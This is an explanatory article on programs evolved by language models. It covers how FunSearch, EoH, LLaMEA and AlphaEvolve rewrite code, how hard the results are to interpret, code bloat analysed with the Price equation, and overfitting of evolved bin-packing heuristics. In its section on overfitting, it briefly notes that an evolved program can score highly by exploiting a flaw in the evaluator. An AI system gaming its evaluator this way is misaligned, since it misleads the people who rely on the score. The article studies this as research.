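# Transparency of programs evolved by language models: complexity, overfitting, traceability and the effect of prompt constraints

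## How does a language model evolve a program, and what counts as understanding it?

In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model (LLM) trained on very large collections of human text and code repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve it. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs each version and returns a score, and the versions that score well are rewritten further. A person supplies the evaluator and often a starting program. The search can then run unattended for hundreds to millions of rewrites.

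The result is source code, most often in Python, that anyone who knows the language can read but that may still be very hard to explain. People can only oversee programs whose behaviour they can check and account for, and a model now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026) takes the 90% figure from the company's securities filing.

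Four systems recur in the research. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, evolves one short function inside a program otherwise written by people (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) produces heuristics, rules that give good but not provably best solutions to hard problems (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of Heuristics*). The model describes each idea in plain language, as a "thought", before writing the code, and the search evolves both together. LLaMEA, built at Leiden University, evolves complete optimisation algorithms, one parent and one child at a time (van Stein and Bäck, 2024, *LLaMEA*). AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, extends the method to whole code files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).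 According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaEvolve's results now include better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic quantity in combinatorics.

### Online bin packing

Several of these systems have tackled the same test problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. Scheduling computing jobs has the same structure, and Novikov and colleagues treat each machine in Google's data centres as a bin with two capacities, processor and memory.

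The standard heuristic, BestFit, puts each item into the open bin with the least free space that can still hold it, and opens a new bin only if none can. Suppose bins hold 10 and items of size 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2 arrive in that order.

| Item | Free space in open bins | BestFit's choice | Free space left there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none open | new bin A | 5 |
| 6 | A: 5 | new bin B | 4 |
| 3 | A: 5, B: 4 | B | 1 |
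| 4 | A: 5, B: 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A: 1, B: 1 | new bin C | 8 |

BestFit needs three bins, although two would have been enough, one for 5, 3 and 2 and another for 6 and 4. It puts the item of size 3 into the fuller bin, which leaves a gap of 1 that no later item can fill. Another rule, FirstFit, uses the earliest bin with enough room and happens to pack this sequence into two bins, but BestFit did better than FirstFit on every benchmark that Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried.

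A rule of this kind fits into one small function, which *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) calls a priority function. It takes the size of the item and the free space in each bin, and returns a score for each bin. Fixed code then places the item in the highest-scoring bin. BestFit's priority function just subtracts the free space from the item size, so the tightest fit scores highest. In its bin-packing runs, FunSearch rewrites only the priority function.

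### One turn of the cycle

A run starts from a complete program that works, even if poorly. FunSearch starts its bin-packing runs from BestFit. The fixed code around the evolving function, called the skeleton, keeps the model working on the part that matters and gives it fewer chances to break the rest. AlphaEvolve's users add special comments to mark the blocks that the model may change. EoH and LLaMEA have the model write the first programs from a description of the task.

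Next the search picks one or more parents. It favours good scorers without always taking the best, because a search that only ever rewrites its current champion can get stuck. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, or islands. It draws an island at random and groups the programs there into clusters with identical scores on every input. It then draws cluster $i$, whose score is $s_i$, with probability

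$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the draw nearly even, and a low one concentrates it on the top scorers. Within the cluster, shorter programs have better odds. EoH applies gentler pressure: it ranks its $N$ programs and gives the one at rank $r$ a chance proportional to $1/(r+N)$. With $N = 20$, the best program is only about twice as likely to become a parent as the worst.

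The parents go into a prompt, the text that the model receives. FunSearch's prompt contains two parent functions in order of score, with names ending in v0 and v1, followed by the header of a function ending in v2, whose body the model writes. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include scores, the output of earlier runs, equations and whole research papers. EoH uses five instructions in every round. In two of them, the model sees several parents and is told to write a new program, either as different from them as possible or built on an idea they share. In the other three, it sees one parent and is told to improve it, retune it or remove its redundant parts. LLaMEA's original instruction is just "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm", as quoted in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (Yin, Kononova and colleagues, 2024).

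The model's reply contains the mutation, which may be a full rewrite of the parent program or a list of edits, each pairing a passage of the parent with its replacement. Mutations vary widely in size, and one may change only a single number. An example reply from AlphaEvolve increases the number of blocks in an image-recognition network from three to six and also changes the training method.

The evaluator then runs the child on a set of inputs, such as sequences of items to pack, and combines the results into a score, often the mean. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output. LLaMEA gives a crashed program a score of zero and passes the error message to the model. The score doesn't reflect clarity unless someone writes it into the evaluator, so a tangled program outranks a clean one if it uses one fewer bin.

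Selection determines which programs stay for the next cycle. LLaMEA usually keeps the better of parent and child. EoH adds up to $5N$ children to its population in each round and keeps the best $N$. FunSearch keeps every valid program, but every four hours it clears the half of its islands whose best programs are weakest and restarts each from a copy of a surviving island's best program. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from its model for its published results. EoH's bin-packing runs produced at most 2,000 heuristics, and AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples.

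Researchers were evolving programs long before language models existed. In classical genetic programming, a program is a parse tree, a branching diagram of operations and their inputs. A mutation randomly replaces one branch with another grown from a list of permitted building blocks. Someone who knows the problem has to choose those blocks, and the choice must be made for each problem. In the 2000s, researchers used this method to evolve bin-packing rules, some of which matched FirstFit or BestFit.

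The language model replaces the random edit. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) stress in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* that the program becomes plain text, and they print one mutation in full. Their prompt contains the expression (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0), a list of permitted symbols and a request to rephrase the expression as a new one. The model returned (x0 * x1) + 1. This mutation does not advance the search, because both expressions compute the same value, but the result is tidier, and random edits do not favour tidier code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues count the model's bias towards human-looking code as an advantage over genetic programming.

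### The case for code

That bias is one reason why the makers of these systems present their results as open to inspection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that evolved programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions", where a raw solution is a bare list. One mathematical object that FunSearch found has more than 200,000 vectors, and a few lines of code generate it. The researchers also read the program for a smaller object of the same kind and noticed a symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric objects and raised the best lower bound on a quantity called the cap set capacity from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

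Their narrower comparison with neural networks covers ease of deployment and of verifying that a program meets its specification, but not whether people understand it. Novikov and colleagues also considered interpretability. They chose AlphaEvolve for Google's data centres over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because code has "clear advantages in interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". The evolved heuristic is a single short formula over two ratios and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

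A formula of that size is relatively easy to understand. Herrmann and Pallez dispute the claim even for FunSearch's short bin-packing heuristics, and longer programs are harder to understand. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly by evolving programs that search for a good object within a time limit. They concede that such programs are not easy to interpret, although mathematicians can study the objects that the programs find. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The programs were often thousands of lines long, and although the mathematicians could read all the code, they mostly judged progress from score curves, the constructed objects, pictures of those objects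 and machine-written summaries.

### Readable, interpretable, traceable

Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for different things. A program is *readable* if a person can follow what each line does. It is *interpretable* if a person can correctly predict its results and say why it performs as it does. It is *traceable* if a person can find out where a part of it came from and what that part contributes.

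An invented priority function shows how code can be readable without being interpretable:

```python
def priority(item, room):
    left = room - item
    return (4 * left + 5) % 7
```

Each line is easy to understand. The function calculates how much space the item would leave in a bin, multiplies that by 4, adds 5 and takes the remainder after division by 7. It packs the five items in the table into two bins, which beats BestFit. It puts the item of size 3 in bin A because the 2 units of space left there give a score of 6, against 2 for bin B and 5 for a new bin, but nothing about packing explains why bin A should score highest. If an item of size 8 arrives and then one of size 1, the function opens a second bin even though the first has room for both. A reader can work out any single score by hand, but cannot tell from the formula how the rule will do on a new sequence, or find any reason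 besides luck for its success on this one.

Traceability depends more on the records of a run than on the code. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) call the full record of a run its search trace. It contains the programs, scores, prompts, model choices and links between parents and children. With a trace, a person can follow a program's chain of parents, or lineage, back to the starting program and find the mutation that introduced a particular number, such as the 7. Finding out whether the 7 helps requires an experiment, such as changing the number and running the evaluator again.

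Lineages are simplest when each child has one parent. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) lists this as one advantage of LLaMEA because it makes runs easy to analyse. FunSearch's prompts contain two parents, so a line in the child may come from either parent, both, or the model alone.

### Measures of size and complexity

Researchers measure a program's size and structure because these are easy to measure and plausibly related to interpretability, which no count measures directly. The number of lines of code is the crudest measure and depends on layout. The number of tokens, the short pieces into which a language model splits text, depends less on line breaks but varies from model to model.

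Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points, such as "if" statements and loops, plus one. BestFit's subtraction and the remainder function both have a complexity of 1, the minimum, because neither contains a branch.

Halstead effort, which Maurice Halstead devised in the 1970s, estimates the mental work that a program demands from the symbols in it. Let $n_1$ be the number of distinct operators (signs such as + and =) and $n_2$ the number of distinct operands (variables and constants), and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be their total occurrences. Then

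$$V = (N_1+N_2)\log_2(n_1+n_2), \qquad D = \frac{n_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{n_2}, \qquad E = D \cdot V$$

where $V$ is the volume, $D$ the difficulty and $E$ the effort. Conventions differ on what counts as an operator. If only arithmetic and assignment signs do, BestFit's subtraction has an effort of about 2.4 and the body of the remainder function about 121. So Halstead effort registers a difference that cyclomatic complexity misses. It would also give 121 to a perfectly sensible formula with the same pattern of symbols.

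### Training, validation and test cases

The remainder function did well on five items and failed on two others, so it matters which cases a score comes from. *Training cases* are the inputs that the evaluator uses during the search. *Validation cases* are inputs that researchers keep out of the evaluator and use to choose among the resulting programs or to decide when to stop. *Test cases* are inputs that researchers use only for the final measurement. A program has overfitted if it scores well on the training cases and worse on new ones. If researchers pick the best of a thousand programs by validation score, that score will overstate how well the program performs, and they will need new cases to measure it accurately.

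When Novikov and colleagues evolved a heuristic for speeding up matrix multiplication on Google's chips, they ran the search on half of the input sizes that real users had needed and checked the result on the other half. Pelleriti and colleagues use a similar split that programming contests already provide. They take programs that evolved against public scores and rescore them on the contest's private tests.

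For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues trained on generated sequences as long as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, and tested on all four. On OR1, the evolved heuristic used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for BestFit. On OR4, the set with the longest sequences, it used 2.47% more, against 4.94% for BestFit. They evolved another heuristic for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in real scheduling data. On sequences of 5,000 such items, it used 0.68% more bins than the minimum, against 3.98% for BestFit. Herrmann and Pallez call the best heuristics from these two experiments c12 and c14. Both beat BestFit on longer sequences than those they evolved on, but in each experiment the test items followed the same distribution of sizes as the training items.

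## Why does the code grow as it is mutated?

BestFit's priority function is a single subtraction, so almost any improvement on it takes more code. A rule that avoids leaving a gap of 1, for example, needs a condition or an extra term. This kind of growth improves performance. Researchers use the word *bloat* only for growth in program size without a matching gain in performance. Either kind of growth can happen because longer programs leave more offspring than shorter ones, or because mutations make children longer than their parents.

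### The Price equation

An equation from population genetics separates these two causes. George Price published it in the early 1970s, and *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* applies it to evolutionary algorithms. Let $z_i$ be the length of program $i$ and $w_i$ its fitness, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference in length between its offspring and the program itself. The average length then changes from one generation to the next by

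$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

where a bar marks an average over the parents and E is also such an average. The covariance, Cov, is the average of $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive when longer programs have higher fitness. The second term is the average change that mutation makes, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

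Fitness here means a program's expected number of offspring, not the evaluator's score. A program that survives unchanged into the next generation counts as one of its own offspring. The score affects length only through its effect on the number of offspring. EoH, for instance, chooses parents by rank, so a program with a large lead in score can expect no more offspring than one with a small lead.

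Take four programs:

| Length (lines) | Fitness (offspring) | Total lines if offspring keep the parent's length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 |

The average length is 35 lines and the average fitness is 2. The covariance of length and fitness is 310/4 − 2 × 35 = 7.5, and dividing it by the average fitness gives growth of 3.75 lines per generation. A direct count gives the same result. The eight offspring have 310 lines in total, so the average length has risen to 38.75 even though no mutation has lengthened a program.

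Suppose that mutation adds 8 lines to each child of the 50-line program and does not change the length of the other children. The plain average of that change over the four parents is 2 lines, but the second term is 3 because three of the eight offspring have the extra lines. Total growth is then 6.75 lines. To hold the average at 35, mutations would have to remove an average of 3.75 lines per child.

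The online essay *Fruit of Preterition* describes the equation as a two-line consequence of how fractions add up. The equation holds for any population, so it can show where growth enters but not why. A positive covariance means that longer programs had more offspring, but their extra length may not have been the cause.

The equation must also be applied carefully to a search like LLaMEA, which usually keeps one program at a time. With a single parent, length does not vary, so the covariance is zero and the second term contains all the growth. Suppose the model writes ten children of a 100-line program, five of them 10 lines longer and five 10 lines shorter, and only one of the longer ones beats the parent. The surviving program is 10 lines longer than its parent, although the average change from mutation was zero. To separate mutation from selection, researchers must also record the rejected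 children. The average change in length over all ten children measures the effect of mutation, and the difference between the survivor's change and that average measures the effect of selection.

### Bloat before language models

In the early 1990s, genetic programming researchers noticed that the average program size in a run often stayed steady for some generations and then grew rapidly, without a matching rise in score. In most of their explanations, selection causes this growth.

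In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) used mutation alone to evolve programs that guide an artificial ant along a trail, and compared runs with and without selection. Using Price's theorem, they traced the growth to selection. They argue that late in a run, a search with a fixed evaluator rarely finds better programs and mostly finds programs that do as well as existing ones. Far more of these equally good programs are long than short. With the symbols x, 0, 1, +, − and *, for example, there is one way to write x with no operation and there are five ways with one: x + 0, 0 + x, x − 0, x * 1 and 1 * x. With two operations there are more than 50. A search that doesn't select for length will therefore drift towards longer programs with the same behaviour.

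Another explanation is that idle code protects a program from harmful mutations. If a program has 10 lines and all of them matter, every random one-line edit changes a line that matters. If it also has 90 lines that do nothing, nine edits out of ten leave its behaviour intact. The longer program is no better at the task, but more of its offspring work, so its lineage is more likely to survive.

Classical crossover swaps branches between two parse trees. On average it inserts as much code as it removes, so the second term of the Price equation is zero and all growth must come from selection. Crossover also produces many tiny programs that cannot solve anything, and the average size rises when selection discards them. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, showed how the standard equation for program size relates to Price's theorem, and used the result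 to set a length penalty that keeps the average size near a chosen target.

Bloat has limits even without a size penalty. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), some populations ran for tens of thousands of generations. For tens or hundreds of generations at a time, every program had the same fitness, so selection could not favour any of them and program size wandered up and down. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) mathematically analyses a search with one parent and one child, the scheme that LLaMEA later adopted. On two simple test problems, bloat stays modest, and making deletions more likely than insertions biases the search towards shorter programs.

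### What a language model may add

In genetic programming, a person sets the balance between insertions and deletions, but nobody sets it when a language model mutates the code. Some of the older theory probably still applies, since there are more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour. The padding argument is weaker, because a model doesn't choose lines at random and can often recognise code that does nothing. Growth may also have causes specific to language models, but most of those proposed are still conjecture.

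One possible reason is how the models are trained. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, reports that such code is often longer than necessary and points to two plausible causes. Training on human preferences can reward longer answers, and GRPO, a widely used method of training on checkable answers, has a mathematical bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. The evidence for both effects is about responses in general, and nobody had tested whether either one causes poor code.

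The wording of the prompt may also contribute to growth. When a prompt asks for an improvement, as LLaMEA's does, the easiest way to comply may be to add a special case or another stage, since deleting a line risks breaking something that works, though this is a guess about how models respond. EoH's instruction to remove redundant parts partly offsets any such effect.

The model can also copy code from parent programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes crossover as a step in which a language model reads two or more parents and combines their ideas. The crudest way to combine two programs is to keep both and add a condition that chooses between them. If every crossover did this, program length would double each generation, and a 50-line program would grow to 51,200 lines after ten generations.

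A model can combine two programs while adding little code. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows parts of two parent programs and their child. The programs are rules for choosing parents in symbolic regression, a search for formulas that fit data. In most places, the child's numbers fall between those of its parents. In one place, the first parent divides a penalty by a number that rises smoothly during the run, and the second always divides it by 10. The child divides it by 5 in the first half of the run and by 10 in the second. This replaces a smooth formula and a constant with a branch, which adds perhaps a line or two. One example cannot show how often this happens.

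### Length and score in recorded runs

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It draws each run as a graph in which every program is a point and arrows lead from parents to children. A program's position depends on up to 26 features of its code. Most of these describe the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code nest. They include the tree's depth, its number of nodes and how the nodes connect. The other features cover cyclomatic complexity, the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Tokens here are the words, numbers and symbols of the programming language, not a language model's tokens.

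The study covers three tasks. In black-box optimisation, the evolved programs search for the lowest value of a function that they can only sample. The evaluator ran them on 24 standard functions of five variables and allowed 10,000 samples per run. LLaMEA evolved these programs with GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models now several generations old. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write programs without giving it any parent programs.

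The other tasks were online bin packing and the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the second task, the evolved heuristic guides an existing search method by penalising links between cities that the search uses too often. On both tasks, van Stein and colleagues compared EoH with LLaMEA-HPO, a version of LLaMEA that tunes a program's numerical settings separately.

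Token counts rose consistently over the runs of the LLaMEA systems, most of all with GPT-4o. Code for the travelling salesperson problem also became more complex as the number of evaluations grew. The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each feature tracked the score. The correlation is 1 if the programs' order by that feature matches their order by score, and −1 if it is the reverse.

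| Task | Features with the strongest links to score | Which programs tended to score better |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | average cyclomatic complexity, number of parameters | more complex |
| Online bin packing | average and maximum depth of the syntax tree | more complex |
| Travelling salesperson | average cyclomatic complexity, most connections at one node | simpler |

These patterns vary within a task. With GPT-4-Turbo, black-box programs with deeper syntax trees on average scored better, but with GPT-4o they scored worse. For EoH on the travelling salesperson problem, no feature was strongly linked to score.

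If better scores bring more offspring, growth through selection would require a positive correlation between length and score, which the first two tasks show. But this correlation could also arise without selection. If each mutation added a useless line while the score improved for some other reason, late programs would be both longer and better than early ones, and length would correlate with score across the run. Comparing programs from the same stage of a run would avoid this problem.

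The travelling salesperson result is more informative because the code grew even though simpler programs tended to score better. Selection should, if anything, have shortened the code, which suggests that the model's rewriting added to it. The growth and the correlation were not measured with exactly the same features, but van Stein and colleagues found that their complexity measures mostly rise and fall together.

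Evolved programs do not always grow. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, programs for mathematical problems got longer, while those for programming contests, which started out large, stayed about the same size.

The way parents and survivors are chosen may also affect growth. Hemberg and colleagues evolved formulas with GPT-3.5-turbo in two ways, with ten formulas per generation for 30 generations. In one version, the model wrote the new formulas and also chose the parents and survivors, and the average formula kept getting longer. In the other, the model only wrote the formulas, and each parent was the better scorer of two formulas drawn at random. The average length in that version rose until about generation 15 and then levelled off. The model received the same instructions for mutation and crossover in both versions, so the difference probably comes from selection. Both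 versions also simplified formulas automatically, which may hide some of the growth, and both produced shorter formulas than classical genetic programming did.

Zhang and colleagues give the clearest evidence of bloat. They ran their search with and without a length limit in the prompt and a selection rule that prefers shorter code. In one comparison with GPT-4.1 Mini, the best program had a median length of 43 lines with both measures and 80 without them, at the same score of 0.84. With GPT-5 Mini, the medians were 50 and 124 lines, again at equal scores. When the researchers also removed expert advice about good selection rules from the prompt, the unrestricted programs reached 222 lines with GPT-4.1 Mini, in the only run that finished within 24 hours, and a median of 211 lines with GPT-5 Mini. These programs scored no better than restricted programs of about 40 lines.

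In these unrestricted runs, the search drew two parents at random for 19 of every 20 children, requiring only that the parents' scores differ. The best program was the parent of the twentieth. The children then replaced the whole old population except the best program. So for most programs, a higher score did not mean more offspring, and the covariance term could contribute little to growth. There was still some selection, because the search discarded children that crashed or ran too slowly and the best program had extra offspring. Even so, the model's rewriting is the more likely source of most of the extra code.

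### Mutation with no selection at all

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection. They had a language model mutate a program, used the first valid mutation as the next parent regardless of its quality, and repeated this for 300 steps. The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a language with only 17 words. Three of these words control the order of actions (a condition, a loop and a sequence of two steps). The rest are logical operators, sensors, directions and actions.

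To distinguish new structures from small substitutions, the researchers reduced each program to a *skeleton*. The program `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` becomes `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. A program that checks for a hazard on the left and then either waits or turns right has the same skeleton.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. ChatGPT wrote 50 versions of the mutation instruction, and each was run from three starting programs of different sizes, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure the model had already used. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons, while classical mutation visited about 143 per chain from the same starting programs. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between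 two programs.

The wording of the prompt had a large and unpredictable effect on how many skeletons the model visited. With "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications", it visited an average of 140 over 30 repeated chains, about as many as classical mutation. With "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", the average was 1.7. The number also varied between models, from as few as 1 skeleton in a chain for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on. The comparison between models is less reliable, because each of the seven models ran each of four prompts only once.

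Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct skeletons rather than lengths, but their counts imply that repeated mutation by a language model did not produce sustained growth in most chains. Programs with the same skeleton have the same number of parts, so a chain that keeps returning to fewer than 20 skeletons may jump to a larger size early on but cannot keep growing. The lack of sustained growth fits Langdon and Poli's finding that growth in their ant programs depended on selection.

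This is hard to apply to Python, however, because the small language has no variables, helper functions, comments or numerical settings, so a model has few of its usual ways to lengthen a program. Gurkan and colleagues say that richer languages may behave differently. Almost all of their prompts asked for a change rather than an improvement, and the model saw no scores and no second parent, so the experiment leaves out most of the suspected causes of growth in real runs. The figure of 143 shows that the language allows many more structures than the model used, but it isn't evidence about growth, because the researchers limited classical mutation to trees four levels deep.

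A direct test would repeat these chains in Python with an instruction to improve the program, and record the length at every step. The closest study is *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own solutions to 36 problems, with no population and no selection between rival versions. Each stage adds requirements, so the code has to grow. But the benchmark also measures verbosity, the fraction of the code that is redundant, which useful additions alone would not raise. Verbosity rose in most of the agents' projects, and faster than in a sample of Python projects maintained by people. These results and those of Zhang and colleagues make it likely that in ordinary code the second term of the Price equation is positive, and that a language model can cause bloat even when selection does not favour longer programs.

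## When does an evolved program overfit?

The program that selection keeps usually looks better than it is. Its high score may be partly luck on the training cases. The program may work well only on the distribution of cases it evolved on, which includes, for example, how often each item size occurs. Or it may exploit a mistake in the evaluator. Changing the test can tell these causes apart.

| Cause of the high score | New cases, same distribution | New cases, another distribution | Corrected evaluator |
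|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on the training cases | score falls | score falls | score holds |
| Specialisation to one distribution | score holds | score falls | score holds |
| Flaw in the evaluator | score holds | score usually holds | score falls |

A program that exploits the evaluator does not overfit in the usual sense, because its inflated score carries over to new cases. But like overfitting, it results from a search that keeps whatever raises the score.

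### Luck on the training cases

Suppose a search produces 1,000 heuristics that are all equally good. On any single case, a heuristic's score differs from its true average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over $n$ cases shrinks that spread to $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.89 points for five cases. The search keeps the heuristic with the highest average. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks better than it is by about

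$$3.24 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points.}$$

With 500 cases the same calculation gives 0.29 points. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of cases. A million candidates, roughly what FunSearch needed for its published results, would raise the figure for five cases from 2.9 to only about 4.3 points.

The scores of real candidates are correlated. A child that differs from its parent in one constant will do well and badly on mostly the same cases, so the search has less chance variation to select from. If the scores of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about 1.45 points.

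Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true averages had a standard deviation of 0.89 points, as large as the spread from luck, the winner would lead the average candidate by about 4.1 points, and half of that lead would come from higher quality. Luck should therefore matter most late in a run, when most new programs are about as good as their parents.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured this effect on agentic scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The scaffolds had to solve questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. A scaffold's accuracy varies between attempts because the model's answers vary. Three search methods chose scaffolds by their accuracy over three attempts at each 2024 question, and the researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

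Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three methods, but by only about 5% for a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. Harder questions therefore probably explain only part of the drop. The hand-written scaffold also beat all the winning programs on the 2025 questions. The researchers then ran the winning programs ten times on the 2024 questions, and their accuracy was lower than the searches had recorded, although the programs and questions were the same.

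More attempts reduce the effect of this luck but cost money. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5% would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual number. Gideoni and colleagues suggest scoring every scaffold cheaply and repeating the evaluation only for the top 20%, which they estimate costs half as much as evaluating all of them thoroughly. Using this procedure and a stricter way of comparing scaffolds, they found one that did about as well on the test questions as a majority vote over ten answers.

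A program's score can drop between search and test because of luck, specialisation or both, and the drop alone doesn't show which. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The programs became more complicated during the run, and on test data they improved on the starting program by less than the search scores had suggested. The gap between public and private contest scores that Pelleriti and colleagues examine is ambiguous in the same way.

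### Specialisation to one distribution

FunSearch's heuristics c12 and c14 had beaten BestFit only on the item-size distributions on which they had evolved. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested them on many others, comparing five evolved heuristics with five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Each instance is a sequence of items with a bin capacity, and the capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. The researchers left out two standard datasets that closely matched the training cases of some heuristics. Many of the remaining datasets were designed for packing with all items known in advance, so they shuffled those items into a random order.

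The hand-made group contained BestFit, FirstFit, NextFit (which keeps only one bin open), WorstFit (which uses the emptiest bin), and Almost Worst-Fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first). The evolved group contained c12, c14, another FunSearch heuristic called FS2, the best heuristic from EoH, and EoC, which comes from a version of EoH that evolves code without the plain-language thoughts.

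The main measure was average excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins a heuristic uses exceeds the theoretical minimum (total item size divided by bin capacity). The results for seven of the ten heuristics show the range.

| Heuristic | Origin | Overall rank | Results on single datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestFit | hand-made | 1st | best on all but two |
| c12 | evolved on OR1-type items | 2nd | tied for best on one |
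| EoC | evolved on Weibull items | 4th | best on the only Weibull dataset |
| FS2 | evolved on OR1-type items | 8th | best on one |
| EoH's heuristic | evolved on Weibull items | 8th | never best, never worst |
| NextFit | hand-made | 9th | never best |
| c14 | evolved on Weibull items | 10th | worst on all twelve |

Different passages of the paper give eighth place to FS2 and to EoH's heuristic, but c14's rank is clear. On average, c14 used 113.21% more bins than the minimum, which is more than twice as many, while BestFit used 5.85% more. c14 did at least as well as every other heuristic on only one of the 6,064 instances. In the median dataset, BestFit did so on 92% of instances, EoC on 50% and FirstFit on 18%.

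Yet c14 is excellent on the kind of items it evolved for. When Sim and colleagues ran it on sequences of 10,000 such items, it exceeded the minimum by 0.37%, against 4.00% for BestFit. But it came last even on the benchmark's own Weibull dataset, whose parameters differ from those of c14's training cases. So c14 is specialised to a narrower range than Weibull distributions in general, and a user who knew only that it was "evolved on Weibull items" could not have told where it was safe to use.

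The researchers also evolved new instances to find out where each heuristic does well. They drew item sizes from a single distribution and searched for orderings that one heuristic packed into fewer bins than any other. They found 100 such instances for every heuristic except NextFit, for which they found none. They then tested each heuristic on the 800 instances evolved for the other eight. FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, c12 on 20%, BestFit on 12% and c14 on none. FS2 rose from eighth place to first, probably because the item sizes in all the new instances came from the distribution on which it had evolved, while sizes in the benchmark datasets vary widely. Sim and colleagues conclude that FS2 and c12 handle new sequences from a familiar distribution better than they handle new distributions.

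Evolved heuristics contain many fixed numbers, such as the thresholds in c12, and the researchers also tried retuning these. For four of the five heuristics they used a standard tuning program with five instances from the heuristic's own training distribution. EoC has only two such numbers, so they tried every combination within small ranges, and none improved on the original. Over the whole benchmark, tuning changed the average excess of the other four by at most 2.5% in either direction. The effect on c12's home datasets was much larger:

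| Excess bins (%) | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestFit | 5.81 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 4.94 |
| c12 | 5.30 | 4.19 | 3.11 | 2.47 |
| c12 after tuning | 5.71 | 6.06 | 5.54 | 5.16 |

Tuning removed nearly all of c12's advantage and made it worse than BestFit on OR3 and OR4. Sim and colleagues take the tuning results overall as a sign that the heuristics are too specialised for tuning to help. For this table, a likely explanation is that the chosen settings did well on the tuning cases by luck. The tuning program compared many settings on only five cases, and its choice did worse even on OR1, which has the same distribution as those cases.

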